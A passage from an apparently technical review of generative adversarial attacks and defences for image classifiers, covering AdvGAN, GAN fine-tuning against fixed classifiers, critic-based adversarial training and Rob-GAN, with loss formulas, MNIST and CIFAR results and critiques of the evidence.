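On MNIST, with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, a generator trained with the full loss fooled the classifier in 98.3% of cases. The success rate dropped to 91.1% without the discriminator, and to 86.2% when Xiao and colleagues also replaced the hinge term with a plain penalty on the size of the perturbation. They suggest that images fool classifiers more often when they look more like real data. The comparison measured only how often the attack succeeded, so it is unknown how much the discriminator improves the images'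 appearance.

The AdvGAN study tested the appearance of its images with 100 photographs of the ImageNet type, each altered so that Inception-v3 gave it a randomly chosen wrong label. People saw each original beside its altered version for two seconds and then chose the more realistic one. They chose the altered image in 49.4% of 500 choices, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points by the usual formula. This is close to what guessing would give, but each pixel could change by at most 0.01, which is less than three of the 255 brightness steps if values run from 0 to 1. People would struggle to see almost any change that small, and the study did not compare AdvGAN's changes with ordinary noise of the same strength.

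AdvGAN did much worse against defended classifiers. Xiao and colleagues trained the generator against an undefended classifier, then tried its examples on adversarially trained versions, where between 5.6% and 29.5% succeeded. AdvGAN beat both rival attacks in 14 of 15 comparisons, but the rivals' success rates were also low. Xiao and colleagues also report "accuracy" of 88.93% and 92.76% in a public contest to attack the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. Those figures are the classifier's accuracy under attack, so the attack succeeded on at most 11% and 7% of images.

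Another experiment offers limited evidence about training a generator against a changing classifier. When an attacker can only query a classifier, AdvGAN trains a copy of it and attacks the copy. When Xiao and colleagues trained the copy once on ordinary images, the adversarial examples fooled one hidden MNIST classifier 30.7% of the time. When they alternated between updating the generator and updating the copy on the generator's latest images, the rate rose to 93.4%.

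AdvGAN is the right choice for quickly making many examples from labeled images. Because the perturbation is small, it is reasonable to keep each image's original label without checking it. But such small perturbations cannot give an object a new shape or show it from another viewpoint, so a classifier trained on AdvGAN's output still learns mainly from small changes to existing pictures.

### Fine-tuning the generator against one classifier

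Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, wanted entirely new images at the speed of a trained network. They take a GAN whose generator receives a class label and change its weights until a large share of its images fool one fixed classifier. Their attack loss for an untargeted attack is

$$l_{\text{attack}}=f(x)_y-\max_{c\neq y}f(x)_c,$$

where f(x)_c is the classifier's score for class c and y is the intended class. Suppose that the generator should produce a 7. If the classifier scores the image 5 for "7" and 4 for its next-best answer, the loss is +1. If another digit leads "7" by 3, the loss is −3. The generator must also keep its ordinary loss low, which means making images that the discriminator rates as real.

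Adding the two losses together crippled the training. To see why, Dunn and colleagues scaled the gradient of each loss to length 1 and took their dot product, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For random directions, its magnitude would rarely exceed 0.001, but it tended towards −1 as training went on.

Their explanation is that adversarial examples lie close to almost every point in the space of images, while realistic images occupy only a small part of it, so the quickest way to fool a classifier is usually to add details that make an image less realistic. The discriminator learns to recognise those details, and its gradient trains the generator to remove them.

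Calculus also gives a reason to expect a cosine similarity near −1 once training settles on a compromise. At a minimum of the sum of two losses, their gradients must cancel, so they are equal in size and opposite in direction unless both are zero. A value near −1 means that following the gradient of the sum will not lead the generator from a poor compromise to a better one, but it does not prove that images cannot be both realistic and misleading.

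Dunn and colleagues combine three remedies. The first is realistic pretraining, which trains the GAN on the ordinary loss alone. The GAN then already produces realistic images when fine-tuning starts, so good adversarial examples are more likely to be nearby, and the gradients conflict far less.

They also replace the sum with a product:

$$l_{\text{finetune}}=s(l_{\text{ordinary}})\cdot s(l_{\text{attack}}-\kappa),\qquad s(l)=\begin{cases}1+e^{l}&\text{if } l\le 0\\ 2+l&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

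The constant κ sets how confidently wrong the classifier should be, and the paper sets it to 0. As a loss decreases, the function s falls steadily while the loss is positive and then levels off towards 1. The table shows the effect when the ordinary loss is −1. Its last two columns show how fast the product falls as each loss is lowered.

| Attack loss | Product | Rate for the attack loss | Rate for the ordinary loss |
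|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (not fooled) | 3.00 × 1.37 = 4.10 | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| −1 (fooled) | 1.37 × 1.37 = 1.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −3 (fooled by a wide margin) | 1.05 × 1.37 = 1.44 | 0.07 | 0.39 |

Lowering the attack loss from +1 to −1 reduces the product by 2.23, but lowering it from −1 to −3 reduces it by only another 0.44. Once the classifier is fooled, the generator can therefore reduce the product more by improving realism than by strengthening the attack. With a plain sum, reducing either loss by 1 would always reduce the total by 1, so the generator would keep making misclassified images even more strongly misclassified.

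One weakness is that the ordinary loss has no natural zero when it comes from a Wasserstein critic. Adding 5 to all of the critic's scores would not affect the critic's training, but it would lower the generator's ordinary loss by 5. The point at which an image counts as realistic enough under s is therefore partly arbitrary.

Even with the product loss, training tended to favor the attack over realism. Nearly 100% of the images fooled the classifier, but they were noticeably unrealistic. The method therefore adds an "attack rate" μ, the probability that the generator uses the product loss at a given training step. Otherwise, it uses the ordinary loss. At μ = 0.1, about nine steps in ten train for realism alone. With a higher μ, the images fool the classifier more often but look less realistic.

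### What people saw in the fine-tuned images

Dunn and colleagues asked people to judge images generated to fool an MNIST classifier that was provably robust to small changes. In the untargeted attack, people judged that about 80% of the images that fooled the classifier had the intended label. To measure realism, people also tried to pick out one generated digit from among nine real ones. About 50% of the generated digits escaped detection, whereas perfectly realistic ones would have escaped 90% of the time by chance. For an undefended classifier, 90% of the images had the intended label and 60% escaped detection, so fooling the more robust classifier apparently required stranger images.

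Much of the lost realism may have come from the original GAN. Before fine-tuning, its images fooled the classifier far less often, and those that did had the intended label 66% of the time and escaped detection 53% of the time. Fine-tuning raised the share with the intended label by about 14 points and lowered the share that escaped detection by only about 3. This comparison probably makes fine-tuning look a little better than it is, since images that fool a classifier by accident are likely to be among a GAN's worse ones.

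Once tuned, the generator needs a single pass per image, while Song's search needs 100 to 500 steps. Dunn and colleagues put the speed-up at 400 to 2,000 times, not counting the fine-tuning. In one experiment, they tuned the generator for 5,000 steps on batches of 100 images, or 500,000 image updates, and then made 80,000 adversarial examples. Making the same number by search, at 100 steps each, would take 8 million updates. Fine-tuning is therefore better for making tens of thousands of new images against one version of a classifier, and searching is better for a few hundred.

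The method also works on larger images. Dunn and colleagues fine-tuned BigGAN, a large GAN for ImageNet pictures, against a ResNet-152 classifier. Within 40 steps, the classifier mislabeled more than 99% of the GAN's images. Targeted attacks were harder and typically needed on the order of 100 steps to get the chosen wrong label on more than 10% of the images.

Image quality suffered badly in the targeted attacks, with the Inception Score typically falling from 70 to 12. This automatic score is higher when Inception-v3 assigns each image confidently to one class and the whole set to many classes. Images designed to mislead one ImageNet classifier may also confuse Inception-v3, so part of the drop could reflect wrong predictions rather than worse images. Dunn and colleagues suspect that longer fine-tuning would restore some realism. They did not ask people to judge these images, so the share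 that kept the intended label is unknown.

### Thirty rounds of retraining

If a fine-tuned generator can supply adversarial examples so cheaply, a classifier might learn to resist them. Dunn and colleagues tested this on MNIST, using the network design of Mądry and colleagues, by repeating three steps:

1. Reset the GAN to its pretrained state and fine-tune it against the current classifier for 5,000 steps, with an attack rate of 0.4.
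2. Generate 80,000 untargeted examples and add them to the training data with their intended labels.
3. Train the classifier on all the data collected so far until it gets almost everything right.

In the first few rounds, the tuned generator fooled the classifier with more than 80% of its images. The same happened after 30 rounds, when the data would have included about 2.4 million generated examples. The classifier had learned to label the old examples correctly, but a newly tuned generator still produced others that the classifier got wrong.

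A classifier can fit every example one generator has produced and still be vulnerable to the next generator, even if both come from the same pretrained GAN. High accuracy on a stored set of generated examples is therefore weak evidence of robustness. A fair test requires adapting the generator again after the classifier has finished training.

Training against a generator may still work, since the experiment used only one network, one training recipe and digits of 28 by 28 pixels. Dunn and colleagues report no human labels for these rounds, and the attack rate was four times that of the images people had checked. A higher attack rate favours fooling the classifier over realism, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been correct answers to images whose true label had changed. Such images would also have put wrong labels into the training data. If 20% of the labels were wrong, as in the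 earlier test, about 480,000 images would have been mislabelled after 30 rounds.

The training procedure matters too. In the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, every step uses new examples made against the current classifier. Here, each batch of 80,000 examples was made against a version of the classifier that soon changed with further training. Dunn and colleagues used new examples at every step when they trained a classifier against Song's search, and it became resistant within 300 steps. They attribute the difference to the generator, which stays fixed in Song's method and adapts in theirs. This is plausible, but the training schedules also differed, so the experiments cannot separate the two causes.

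### Later attacks

*Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) also searches latent codes, but with a better generator, StyleGAN2, a successor to the StyleGAN that Poursaeed and colleagues use for training. It needs only the classifier's outputs. According to *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026), this attack needs fewer than 20,000 queries. The same paper lists limits that already applied to Zhao's method. The search can reach only images the GAN can produce, inverting a real image introduces errors, and a GAN for faces doesn't work for other subjects.

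Among AdvGAN's successors, *GE-AdvGAN* (2024) aims to make the perturbations fool classifiers other than the one used in training, and *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025) aims for a stronger attack.

Many newer attacks use diffusion models, partly because, as *ScoreAdv* (2025) notes, the early GAN searches produced images of limited quality. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) adjusts an image within the compressed representation that an existing diffusion model uses, without training a new generator.

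Better generators have not removed the conflict between keeping an image realistic and making it fool the classifier. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that pursuing both aims at once often leads to "reward hacking", in which the attack succeeds more often because the image gets worse. They instead adapt the diffusion model to reproduce the original image reliably before attacking the classifier. Dunn's realistic pretraining follows the same order.

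Some of the Oxford group that developed the fine-tuning method later kept the generator's weights fixed and adjusted its layers' activations, the intermediate numbers it computes when generating an image. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* that adjusting early layers changes coarse features such as shape and location, while adjusting later layers changes finer ones. The classifiers they tested were not robust to either kind of change. Ordinary adversarial training on pixel noise made them less robust to coarse changes.

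## Training a classifier against a critic

In the GAN attacks described so far, the discriminator's output trains the generator while the classifier stays fixed. Matyasko and Chau (NeurIPS 2018) use that output to train the classifier instead. A fixed procedure attacks the classifier, a critic compares the resulting images with real ones, and the critic's output changes the classifier's weights. They require, for example, any image that an attack pushes into the class "7" to be indistinguishable from a real 7.

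If faint noise can make a classifier read a 1 as a 7, a critic can easily tell the attacked image from real 7s. The classifier meets the requirement only if the attack has to add the top stroke of a 7 to change its answer. If a classifier met the requirement perfectly, the attack would no longer produce adversarial examples in the strict sense, because people would agree with the classifier's new answers.

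### Matching images together with their labels

The training objective adds a second term to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\min_{f}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\,\mathcal{D}\big[p_{\text{data}}(x,y),\,p_{\text{adv}}(x,y)\big]$$

The first term makes the classifier f fit the labelled images. The second term controls how easily a small change to one of those images can alter the classifier's answer. In that term, 𝒟 is a distance between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. The first distribution, p_data, consists of real images paired with their true labels. To sample from the second, p_adv, one takes a real image, picks a target class other than its own, attacks the image until the classifier gives the target label, and pairs the result with that label. The weight λ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

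Comparing the images without their labels would not work. Suppose that a data set is half 1s and half 7s, and that an invisible change is enough to make the classifier confuse them. The attacked images look exactly like the originals, so the distance between the two sets of images is almost zero, even though the classifier is extremely fragile. Pairing each image with its label removes the overlap, because every image that looks like a 1 has the label "1" in the real data and "7" in the attacked data.

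Unlike adversarial training, this objective sets no limit on the perturbation. Matyasko and Chau argue that a single limit cannot suit every image, since some images lie much closer to another class than others do.

In principle, the objective also discourages the opposite fault, in which a classifier keeps the same label after the image's true class has changed. Tramèr and colleagues found this fault in classifiers trained for large norm balls. If a classifier still labels a digit "3" after it has become a 5, the attack has to keep changing the image, and the result may be too exaggerated to pass for a real 5. Nobody seems to have tested the defence on images of this kind.

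### One critic output per class

Nobody can compute the distance 𝒟 directly, because that would require knowing the probability of every possible image. Matyasko and Chau therefore train a critic to tell the two distributions apart, as in a GAN. The critic has one output per class. For example, D₇(x) estimates the probability that x is a real 7 and not another digit that the attack has altered so that the classifier labels it a 7.

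In the paper, the signs of the two training losses do not match their stated aims. The critic minimises the expression that a GAN discriminator should maximise, and the classifier minimises the logarithm of D_k for its attacked images, which would make them look less real. The two formulas would agree with each other if D_k were the probability that an image is fake, but the critic's loss would then have no lower limit. In standard form, the critic's loss for class k is

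$$L_{D_k}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x|k)}\big[\log D_k(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\neq k}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x|y)}\big[\log\big(1-D_k(A_f(x;k))\big)\big]$$

and the classifier's loss is

$$L_f=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]-\lambda\sum_k \mathbb{E}_{y\neq k}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x|y)}\big[\log D_k(A_f(x;k))\big].$$

Here A_f(x; k) is the image produced by attacking x with target class k. If the critic gives an attacked image a 10% chance of being a real 7, the image adds −log 0.1 = 2.30 to the classifier's loss, before multiplication by λ. A 50% chance adds 0.69. A clean image that the classifier labels correctly with 97% confidence adds only 0.03, so the critic's term can easily dominate the loss once the classifier has learned the training data.

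The critic is a small network with two layers of 1,200 units each. It uses the class label only at its last layer, where each class has its own output. Triple-GAN, an earlier three-player model, feeds the label into every layer of its discriminator. Matyasko and Chau found that their design made the critic more stable and the classifier more robust, but they give no figures for the comparison.

The method uses the gradient penalty from the Wasserstein GAN, although its critic returns probabilities and does not estimate a Wasserstein distance. In a Wasserstein GAN, the penalty usually measures how steeply the critic's scores change at blends of real and generated images, but here it applies to the real and attacked images separately. Adding random noise to each layer's input also makes the critic's task harder.

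Another term, the cycle-consistency loss, compares an image with the result of attacking it twice:

$$L_{\text{cycle}}(y_s,y_t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x|y_s)}\big[\lVert A_f(A_f(x;y_t);y_s)-x\rVert_2\big]$$

If the attack turns a 7 into a 1 and then back into a 7, the result should be close to the original 7. This would be impossible if the attack turned every 7 into the same 1, because the slant and thickness of the original would be lost. Matyasko and Chau borrowed this requirement from programs that translate one kind of picture into another. They report that it stabilises training and improves robustness, but they don't show results without it. Its weight is only 0.01, so its contribution is hard to guess.

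After training, the critic is no longer needed. The finished classifier is an ordinary network that runs at its usual speed, and the critic can protect it only through the weights it helped to train. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, keep their detectors at test time to reject suspicious images, so an attacker has to fool more networks. Matyasko and Chau note that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten detection methods by adapting their attacks to them.

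### The attack in the generator's place

The attack looks for the smallest perturbation r that raises the classifier's probability for the target class k to a chosen confidence C:

$$\min_r \lVert r\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_k(x+r)\ge C.$$

For a deep network this problem has no exact solution, so the attack treats the logarithm of the probability as if it changed in a straight line. Let w be the gradient of log p_k(x) with respect to the pixels. The shortest step that reaches C under this approximation is

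$$r=\frac{\log C-\log p_k(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w,$$

and its length is the difference of the logarithms divided by the length of w.

Suppose the target has a probability of 0.01, the attack must raise it to 0.95, and the gradient has length 2. The difference of the logarithms is log(0.95/0.01) = 4.55, so the step has length 4.55/2 = 2.28. Because the straight line is only an approximation, the probability after this step may be 0.6 instead of 0.95. If the new gradient has length 1, the next step has length log(0.95/0.6) = 0.46. The attack continues until the probability reaches C or no steps remain.

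The same example shows why the estimate uses logarithms. The gradient of the probability itself equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so its length here is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. A straight-line estimate based on the probability would give a step of length 0.94/0.02 = 47, but no two MNIST images can be more than 28 apart.

In ordinary targeted PGD, the user has to choose the step size. Long steps overshoot the goal, and short ones take many iterations. The adaptive step size starts large and shrinks as the attack nears its goal, which matters because the attack has only five iterations during training.

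For this defence, the attack has to push images well inside the target class rather than stop as soon as the predicted label changes. With ten classes, a classifier can label an image "7" with barely more than 10% confidence, and such an image probably keeps much of its original appearance. If training required these borderline images to look like typical 7s to the critic, the classifier would have to put its boundary through the middle of the 7s. One of the paper's reviewers worried that this would leave the classifier with "fractured boundaries".

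Matyasko and Chau set C to the classifier's average confidence on real images of the target class and update it during training. In their illustrations for a trained classifier, attacked digits at the boundary have an average confidence of 34% and look ambiguous, while those with an average confidence of 98% closely resemble real digits of the target class.

The target also matters. They could have chosen it at random, but the classifier became more robust when the attack always aimed at the class with the nearest boundary. Training then goes as follows:

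1. Train the classifier alone for one pass through the data, to get a first estimate of its confidence in each class.
2. Attack each image in a batch of 100, with the nearest other class as the target.
3. Update the critic so that it better separates real images from attacked ones.
4. Update the classifier to label the real images correctly, make the attacked ones more convincing to the critic and lower the cycle-consistency loss.
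5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new images, for 100 passes through the data in all.

### Sending gradients through the attack

In the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, the attacked image counts as a fixed input once the attack has finished. The classifier can still learn from it, because the image passes through the classifier and the loss depends on the answer. In the defence of Matyasko and Chau, the attacked image passes through the critic, which does not contain the classifier's weights. Those weights affect the critic's output only by affecting the attack. For an attacked image x̂ and classifier weights W, the chain rule gives

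$$\frac{\partial \log D_k(\hat{x})}{\partial W}=\frac{\partial \log D_k(\hat{x})}{\partial \hat{x}}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial W}.$$

If we treated x̂ as fixed, the last factor would be zero and the critic would have no effect on the classifier. The gradient therefore has to pass backwards through every step of the attack.

In a linear classifier, for example, the score for "7" is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the gradient for each pixel is that pixel's weight, and an attack adds the most ink where the weights are largest. Suppose that small weights all over the image let the attack turn a 1 into a "7" with faint grey noise. The critic classifies the noisy image as fake, and its gradient points towards less grey in the background and more ink where the top stroke of a 7 belongs. Passing this gradient through the attack reduces the background weights and increases those along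 the stroke. The next attack then produces something more like a stroke.

This also lets training account for how the attack will change when the classifier's weights change. Ordinary adversarial training lacks this information, and Matyasko and Chau argue that it may therefore fit a classifier too closely to the attack used in training.

Training through the attack requires second-order gradients of the form ∂²f/∂x∂W, because each attack step already contains a gradient with respect to the pixels, and training must differentiate that gradient again with respect to the weights. Software can compute their effect without building the full matrix of second derivatives, but it has to keep the intermediate results of every attack step in memory and then work backwards through them. The outward attack takes up to five steps, and the return trip for the cycle-consistency term takes up to five more.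 Matyasko and Chau acknowledge the extra computation but report no training times. It was evidently manageable for small networks on MNIST, but it would be a serious obstacle for a large network trained on photographs.

The rule that ends the attack causes a further difficulty. The attack stops abruptly when an image reaches confidence C, and this switch has no useful gradient. Matyasko and Chau use a straight-through estimator, which replaces the switch with a smooth curve during the backward pass. The attack itself still stops abruptly, so the gradient is slightly biased.

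### Results on MNIST

Matyasko and Chau tested two networks on MNIST. One is fully connected, with three hidden layers of 1,200 units, and the other is LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. They trained each of them ten times with every defence. As their measure of robustness they took the length of the perturbation that an attack needs, divided by the length of the image, and averaged this over the test set:

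$$\rho=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{T}}\frac{\lVert r(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert x\rVert_2}$$

where 𝒯 is the set of test images. A digit with 100 fully inked pixels has length 10, so a value of 0.272 would correspond to a perturbation of length 2.72.

Two of the attacks matter most here. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which is slow but accurate, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. Matyasko and Chau's attack continues until the classifier is as confident in the wrong class as it was in the right one, so it needs larger perturbations. They also had people label the images from their attack.

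| Network | Defence | Clean error | ρ, Carlini-Wagner | ρ, high-confidence attack | People chose target label | People chose original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | none | 1.46% | 0.124 | 0.173 | 0.6% | 98.7% |
| Fully connected | fast-gradient training | 0.90% | 0.210 | 0.299 | 19.0% | 77.2% |
| Fully connected | virtual adversarial training | 0.84% | 0.215 | 0.355 | 35.1% | 59.7% |
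| Fully connected | margin maximisation | 0.84% | 0.230 | 0.453 | 60.5% | 34.5% |
| Fully connected | critic | 1.18% | 0.272 | 0.575 | 88.0% | 9.9% |
| LeNet-5 | none | 0.64% | 0.148 | 0.207 | 2.5% | 96.5% |
| LeNet-5 | fast-gradient training | 0.55% | 0.191 | 0.286 | 19.1% | 75.9% |
| LeNet-5 | virtual adversarial training | 0.60% | 0.195 | 0.330 | 26.8% | 67.7% |
| LeNet-5 | margin maximisation | 0.54% | 0.225 | 0.470 | 81.8% | 13.2% |
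| LeNet-5 | critic | 0.93% | 0.278 | 0.590 | 92.3% | 6.5% |

Virtual adversarial training is a variant that needs no labels for the images it perturbs. Margin maximisation, an earlier defence by the same two researchers, increases the distance between the training images and the classifier's decision boundaries.

Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the average perturbation more than doubles for the fully connected network, from 0.124 to 0.272, and rises from 0.148 to 0.278 for LeNet-5. The advantage over margin maximisation is smaller, at 18% and 24%. The increases are similar under DeepFool, a faster attack that moves towards the nearest boundary, from 0.131 to 0.290 and from 0.157 to 0.288. Neither attack was used in training, so the classifier's robustness is not limited to the attack it was trained on.

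Training against the critic makes LeNet-5 less accurate on clean images. It misclassifies about 93 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, compared with 64 without any defence, while the other three defences all reduce the number of mistakes. The fully connected network's error rate falls from 1.46% to 1.18% with the critic, but the other defences reduce it more.

The average perturbation can be large even if many images are easy to attack. If half the images needed a relative perturbation of 0.05 and the other half needed 0.49, the average would be 0.27, about the same as in the table, but half the images would be easier to attack than those of a typical undefended network. Robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation limit would have revealed such a problem, but the tables don't report it.

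The result also depends on how close the attacks came to the smallest possible perturbation, since a poor attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Matyasko and Chau ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for 1,000 iterations per search instead of the default 10,000, and their later work suggests that even the full-length attack can overestimate robustness. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) introduced a stronger attack and compared it with the full-length Carlini-Wagner attack on three other MNIST networks. For an undefended network, the stronger attack barely reduced the average perturbation, from 1.01 to 0.98 (in absolute length, not as a fraction of the image's length). For a network trained with PGD in the max norm, it cut the average by half, from 2.08 to 1.06, which left that network scarcely better than the undefended one by this measure.

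A weak attack can therefore overstate the robustness of a defended network much more than that of an undefended one. Matyasko and Chau did not include a critic-trained network in this comparison, so it is unknown how much of the earlier improvement would remain under a stronger attack.

### How often people agreed with the classifier

Matyasko and Chau want adversarial images that change the classifier's answer to change people's answers too, so a high share of target labels in the human study counts as a success. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave the target label to 88.0% and 92.3% of the images made against critic-trained networks, compared with 0.6% and 2.5% of those made against undefended networks.

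The workers seem to have been careful, since they gave the original label to 98.7% of the images that fooled the undefended fully connected network. But they chose labels and did not judge realism, so the study does not show that the images passed for real handwriting. Nearly everyone could give the target label to an awkward digit with an obvious pen-like stroke, even if it was easy to recognise as fake.

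It is also unclear how much of the change is due to the critic. Margin maximisation, which involves no critic, reaches 81.8% on LeNet-5. Across all ten networks, the share of target labels rises almost without exception with the size of the perturbation that the high-confidence attack needed, from 0.6% at a relative size of 0.173 to 92.3% at 0.590. Perhaps any defence that forces an attack to make such large changes would get a similar result.

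Size cannot be the whole explanation, since random noise of the same size would not turn a 1 into a 7. Still, comparing two defended networks at equal perturbation sizes would have better isolated the critic's effect and shown whether the critic makes the changes more meaningful or only larger.

### What the reviewers objected to

The conference published three reviews of Matyasko and Chau's submission. The first reviewer thought it excellent, the second approved but admitted to not knowing the field, and the third liked the central idea but thought the paper needed another revision. The third reviewer's main objections were about the attack, its gradients and the human study.

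The reviewer's first objection was that the "novel" attack is the basic iterative attack, a close relative of PGD, with an adaptive step. The final paper still calls the attack novel, but it explains the differences and reports its results alongside those for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The reviewer seems right that the novelty is modest, but the defence does not depend on the attack being novel, and the adaptive step is useful in practice when training allows only five steps.

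The reviewer also suspected that Matyasko and Chau had overlooked the abrupt stopping rule, which biases the gradients. In the final paper, they name the straight-through estimator, acknowledge that it is biased and report that it performs well in practice. They do not measure the bias, which can make training less effective but cannot distort the Carlini-Wagner results, because that attack computes its own gradients on the finished classifier.

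The human study was criticised for lacking statistics and not stating how many people took part. The final version explains that 10,000 test images were divided into 400 assignments of 25, each completed by a different worker, but it still gives no margins of error. If the 10,000 answers are treated as independent, the usual formula gives a margin of about 0.6 points for the 88.0% figure. Even in the worst case, where each worker's 25 answers count as a single answer, the margin is about 3 points. The differences between the critic and the other defences are much larger than that, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. A more lasting weakness is that only one person saw each image, so there is no way to tell how many images people would have disagreed about.

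The most favourable reviewer still found the method somewhat "heuristic" because the extra loss terms seemed arbitrary. The reviewer could not see the purpose of the cycle-consistency term and asked whether the critic and the classifier could be the same network. The reviewer also suggested requiring only that misclassified images not look like their original class. That might be easier to achieve, but an attack that turned every digit into static would meet the requirement.

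### Missing comparisons

The tables include no network trained with PGD, although Matyasko and Chau discuss PGD and acknowledge that it is stronger than the original adversarial training. Their claim to surpass adversarial training is based on the single-step fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.1, a third of the usual limit on MNIST.

The networks in *PDPGD* allow a rough comparison with PGD training. PGD training with a limit on Euclidean distance raised their average Carlini-Wagner perturbation from 1.01 to 2.34, a factor of 2.3, while clean error rose from 0.83% to 1.05%. Under the stronger attack of Matyasko and Chau, the perturbation still rose by a factor of 2.2. Training against the critic raised the relative perturbation by a factor of 2.2 for the fully connected network and 1.9 for LeNet-5. The networks and measures differ, so these ratios don't show which method is better, but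 they suggest that ordinary PGD training might match the critic's robustness on MNIST without second-order gradients.

The experiments also use only MNIST, and Matyasko and Chau left more complex data for future work. Digits suit the method unusually well because a few strokes separate one class from another, and an attack that changes pixels can draw a stroke. Turning a photograph of a cat into a convincing photograph of a lorry is much harder in five gradient steps. If the attack cannot produce a realistic lorry whatever the classifier's weights, the critic will always distinguish the result from a real photograph, and its gradient may disturb the classifier more than guide it.

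Matyasko and Chau released code for training the defence and testing it with the Carlini-Wagner attack, but it was written for TensorFlow 1.9 (2018). No independent group appears to have published a replication or extension of the defence, or an attack designed to defeat it. Matyasko's thesis, *Towards deep neural networks robust to adversarial examples* (2020), presents the defence again and lists robustness to unrestricted adversarial examples as future work. The critic's training images all begin as real digits, whose pixels an attack then changes. A generator like Song and colleagues' starts from a random code and can create digits that this attack would never produce.

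## Training a classifier alongside a generator

Matyasko and Chau train a classifier and a critic but use a fixed attack to make the images. Other schemes also train a generator. Depending on the scheme, the generator alters real images or makes new ones, and its loss favours images that fool the classifier, images that look real, or both.

### A generator in place of the attack

Lee and colleagues use a generator where early adversarial training used the fast gradient sign method. For an image x with label y, the generator receives only Δ, the gradient of the classifier's probability for the right class, and not the image itself. It returns a perturbation G(Δ) and trains to lower

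$$L_G=F(x+G(\Delta))_y+c\,\lVert G(\Delta)\rVert_2^2,$$

where F(·)_y is the classifier's probability for the right class. The classifier trains on the clean and the perturbed image with equal weight, both under the label y. The two networks take turns, with one update each.

The constant c takes the place of a norm limit. A perturbation of length r adds a penalty of cr², so it reduces the generator's loss only if it lowers the right class's probability by more than that. With c = 0.1, a perturbation of length 2 has to lower the probability by more than 0.4, and one longer than about 3.2 can never reduce the loss. Lee and colleagues warn that perturbations become enormous if c is too low and disappear if it is too high, so they had to search for a workable value. The penalty allows larger changes to some images than to others, which Lee and colleagues think helps training because some images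 are much easier to attack.

Lee and colleagues report that their method raised accuracy on clean images from 77.5% to 80.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.3% to 50.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They used a deliberately small network and averaged these results over 50 runs. Fast-gradient training gained at most 0.6 and 1.4 points, respectively. The evidence for robustness is weaker, because they attacked the finished classifier only with single-step gradient methods. Their training also takes three to four times as long as fast-gradient training, roughly enough time for a few PGD steps per image.

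They argue that one generator update per round is enough, because the generator stays near its best response if the classifier changes slowly. But they set the classifier's learning rate to 0.001 and the generator's to 0.000001, so the generator may well have lagged behind its best response.

*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) gives another reason for training a generator: multi-step gradient attacks tend to lack variety. Its method also avoids the search for c, because the generator's last layer bounds its output to keep every perturbation inside a fixed norm ball. Both designs still make only small changes to real images.

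### New images for ordinary adversarial training

*Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2019) uses the generator to enlarge the training set. The paper calls images "fake" if a generator makes them from a random code and a class label, and "adversarial" if they are real training images that PGD has perturbed. The generator is trained to make images that look real and that the classifier labels correctly, and nothing in its loss favours fooling the classifier.

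One network with two outputs acts as both discriminator and classifier. In each round, PGD perturbs a batch of real images, and the network learns to classify the perturbed images and tell them from generated ones. The generator then trains against the updated network. After this joint training, Liu and Hsieh fine-tune only the classifying output on real and generated images perturbed by PGD, and report that this improves accuracy considerably.

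They had to change the loss of the auxiliary-classifier GAN on which they built. Let L_S be the log-probability of correctly telling real from fake, and L_C the log-probability of the right class. In the original scheme the discriminator raises L_S + L_C and the generator raises L_C − L_S, with L_C covering real and fake images alike. Early in training, a generator that should produce a dog may produce a shapeless blob, and the discriminator then has to learn to call the blob a dog. Liu and Hsieh split L_C into a part for real images, L_C1, and a part for fake ones, L_C2:

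$$\text{discriminator: }\max\;(L_S+L_{C1}),\qquad \text{generator: }\max\;(L_{C2}-L_S).$$

Bad fake images can no longer cause the classifier to learn wrong labels during joint training, but they still can during fine-tuning, which uses fake images with their intended labels.

The argument for adding fake images starts from the local Lipschitz value, the length of the loss's gradient at an image. For a small Euclidean distance ε, the worst loss near an image x is approximately

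$$\ell(x)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x\ell(x)\rVert_2,$$

so a classifier is easy to attack wherever this gradient is long. Liu and Hsieh tracked the value while training a network adversarially on CIFAR-10. It settled at a low level on the training images but kept growing on the test images. The classifier had become robust around the images it had trained on, and a generator might supply images from the gaps between them.

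Their generator learns from the same training set as the classifier, and a perfect solution of the GAN game would reproduce only that set. Their further claim that a perfect GAN would reproduce the true distribution of images, and so provide unlimited data, therefore doesn't follow. Any gain has to come from how an imperfect generator fills the gaps between training images, which the theory does not describe.

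There was a gain, however, at least against PGD on CIFAR-10:

| Largest change per pixel | Adversarial training | Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.45% | 81.1% |
| 0.02 | 69.15% | 70.41% |
| 0.04 | 53.74% | 57.43% |
| 0.08 | 23.58% | 30.25% |

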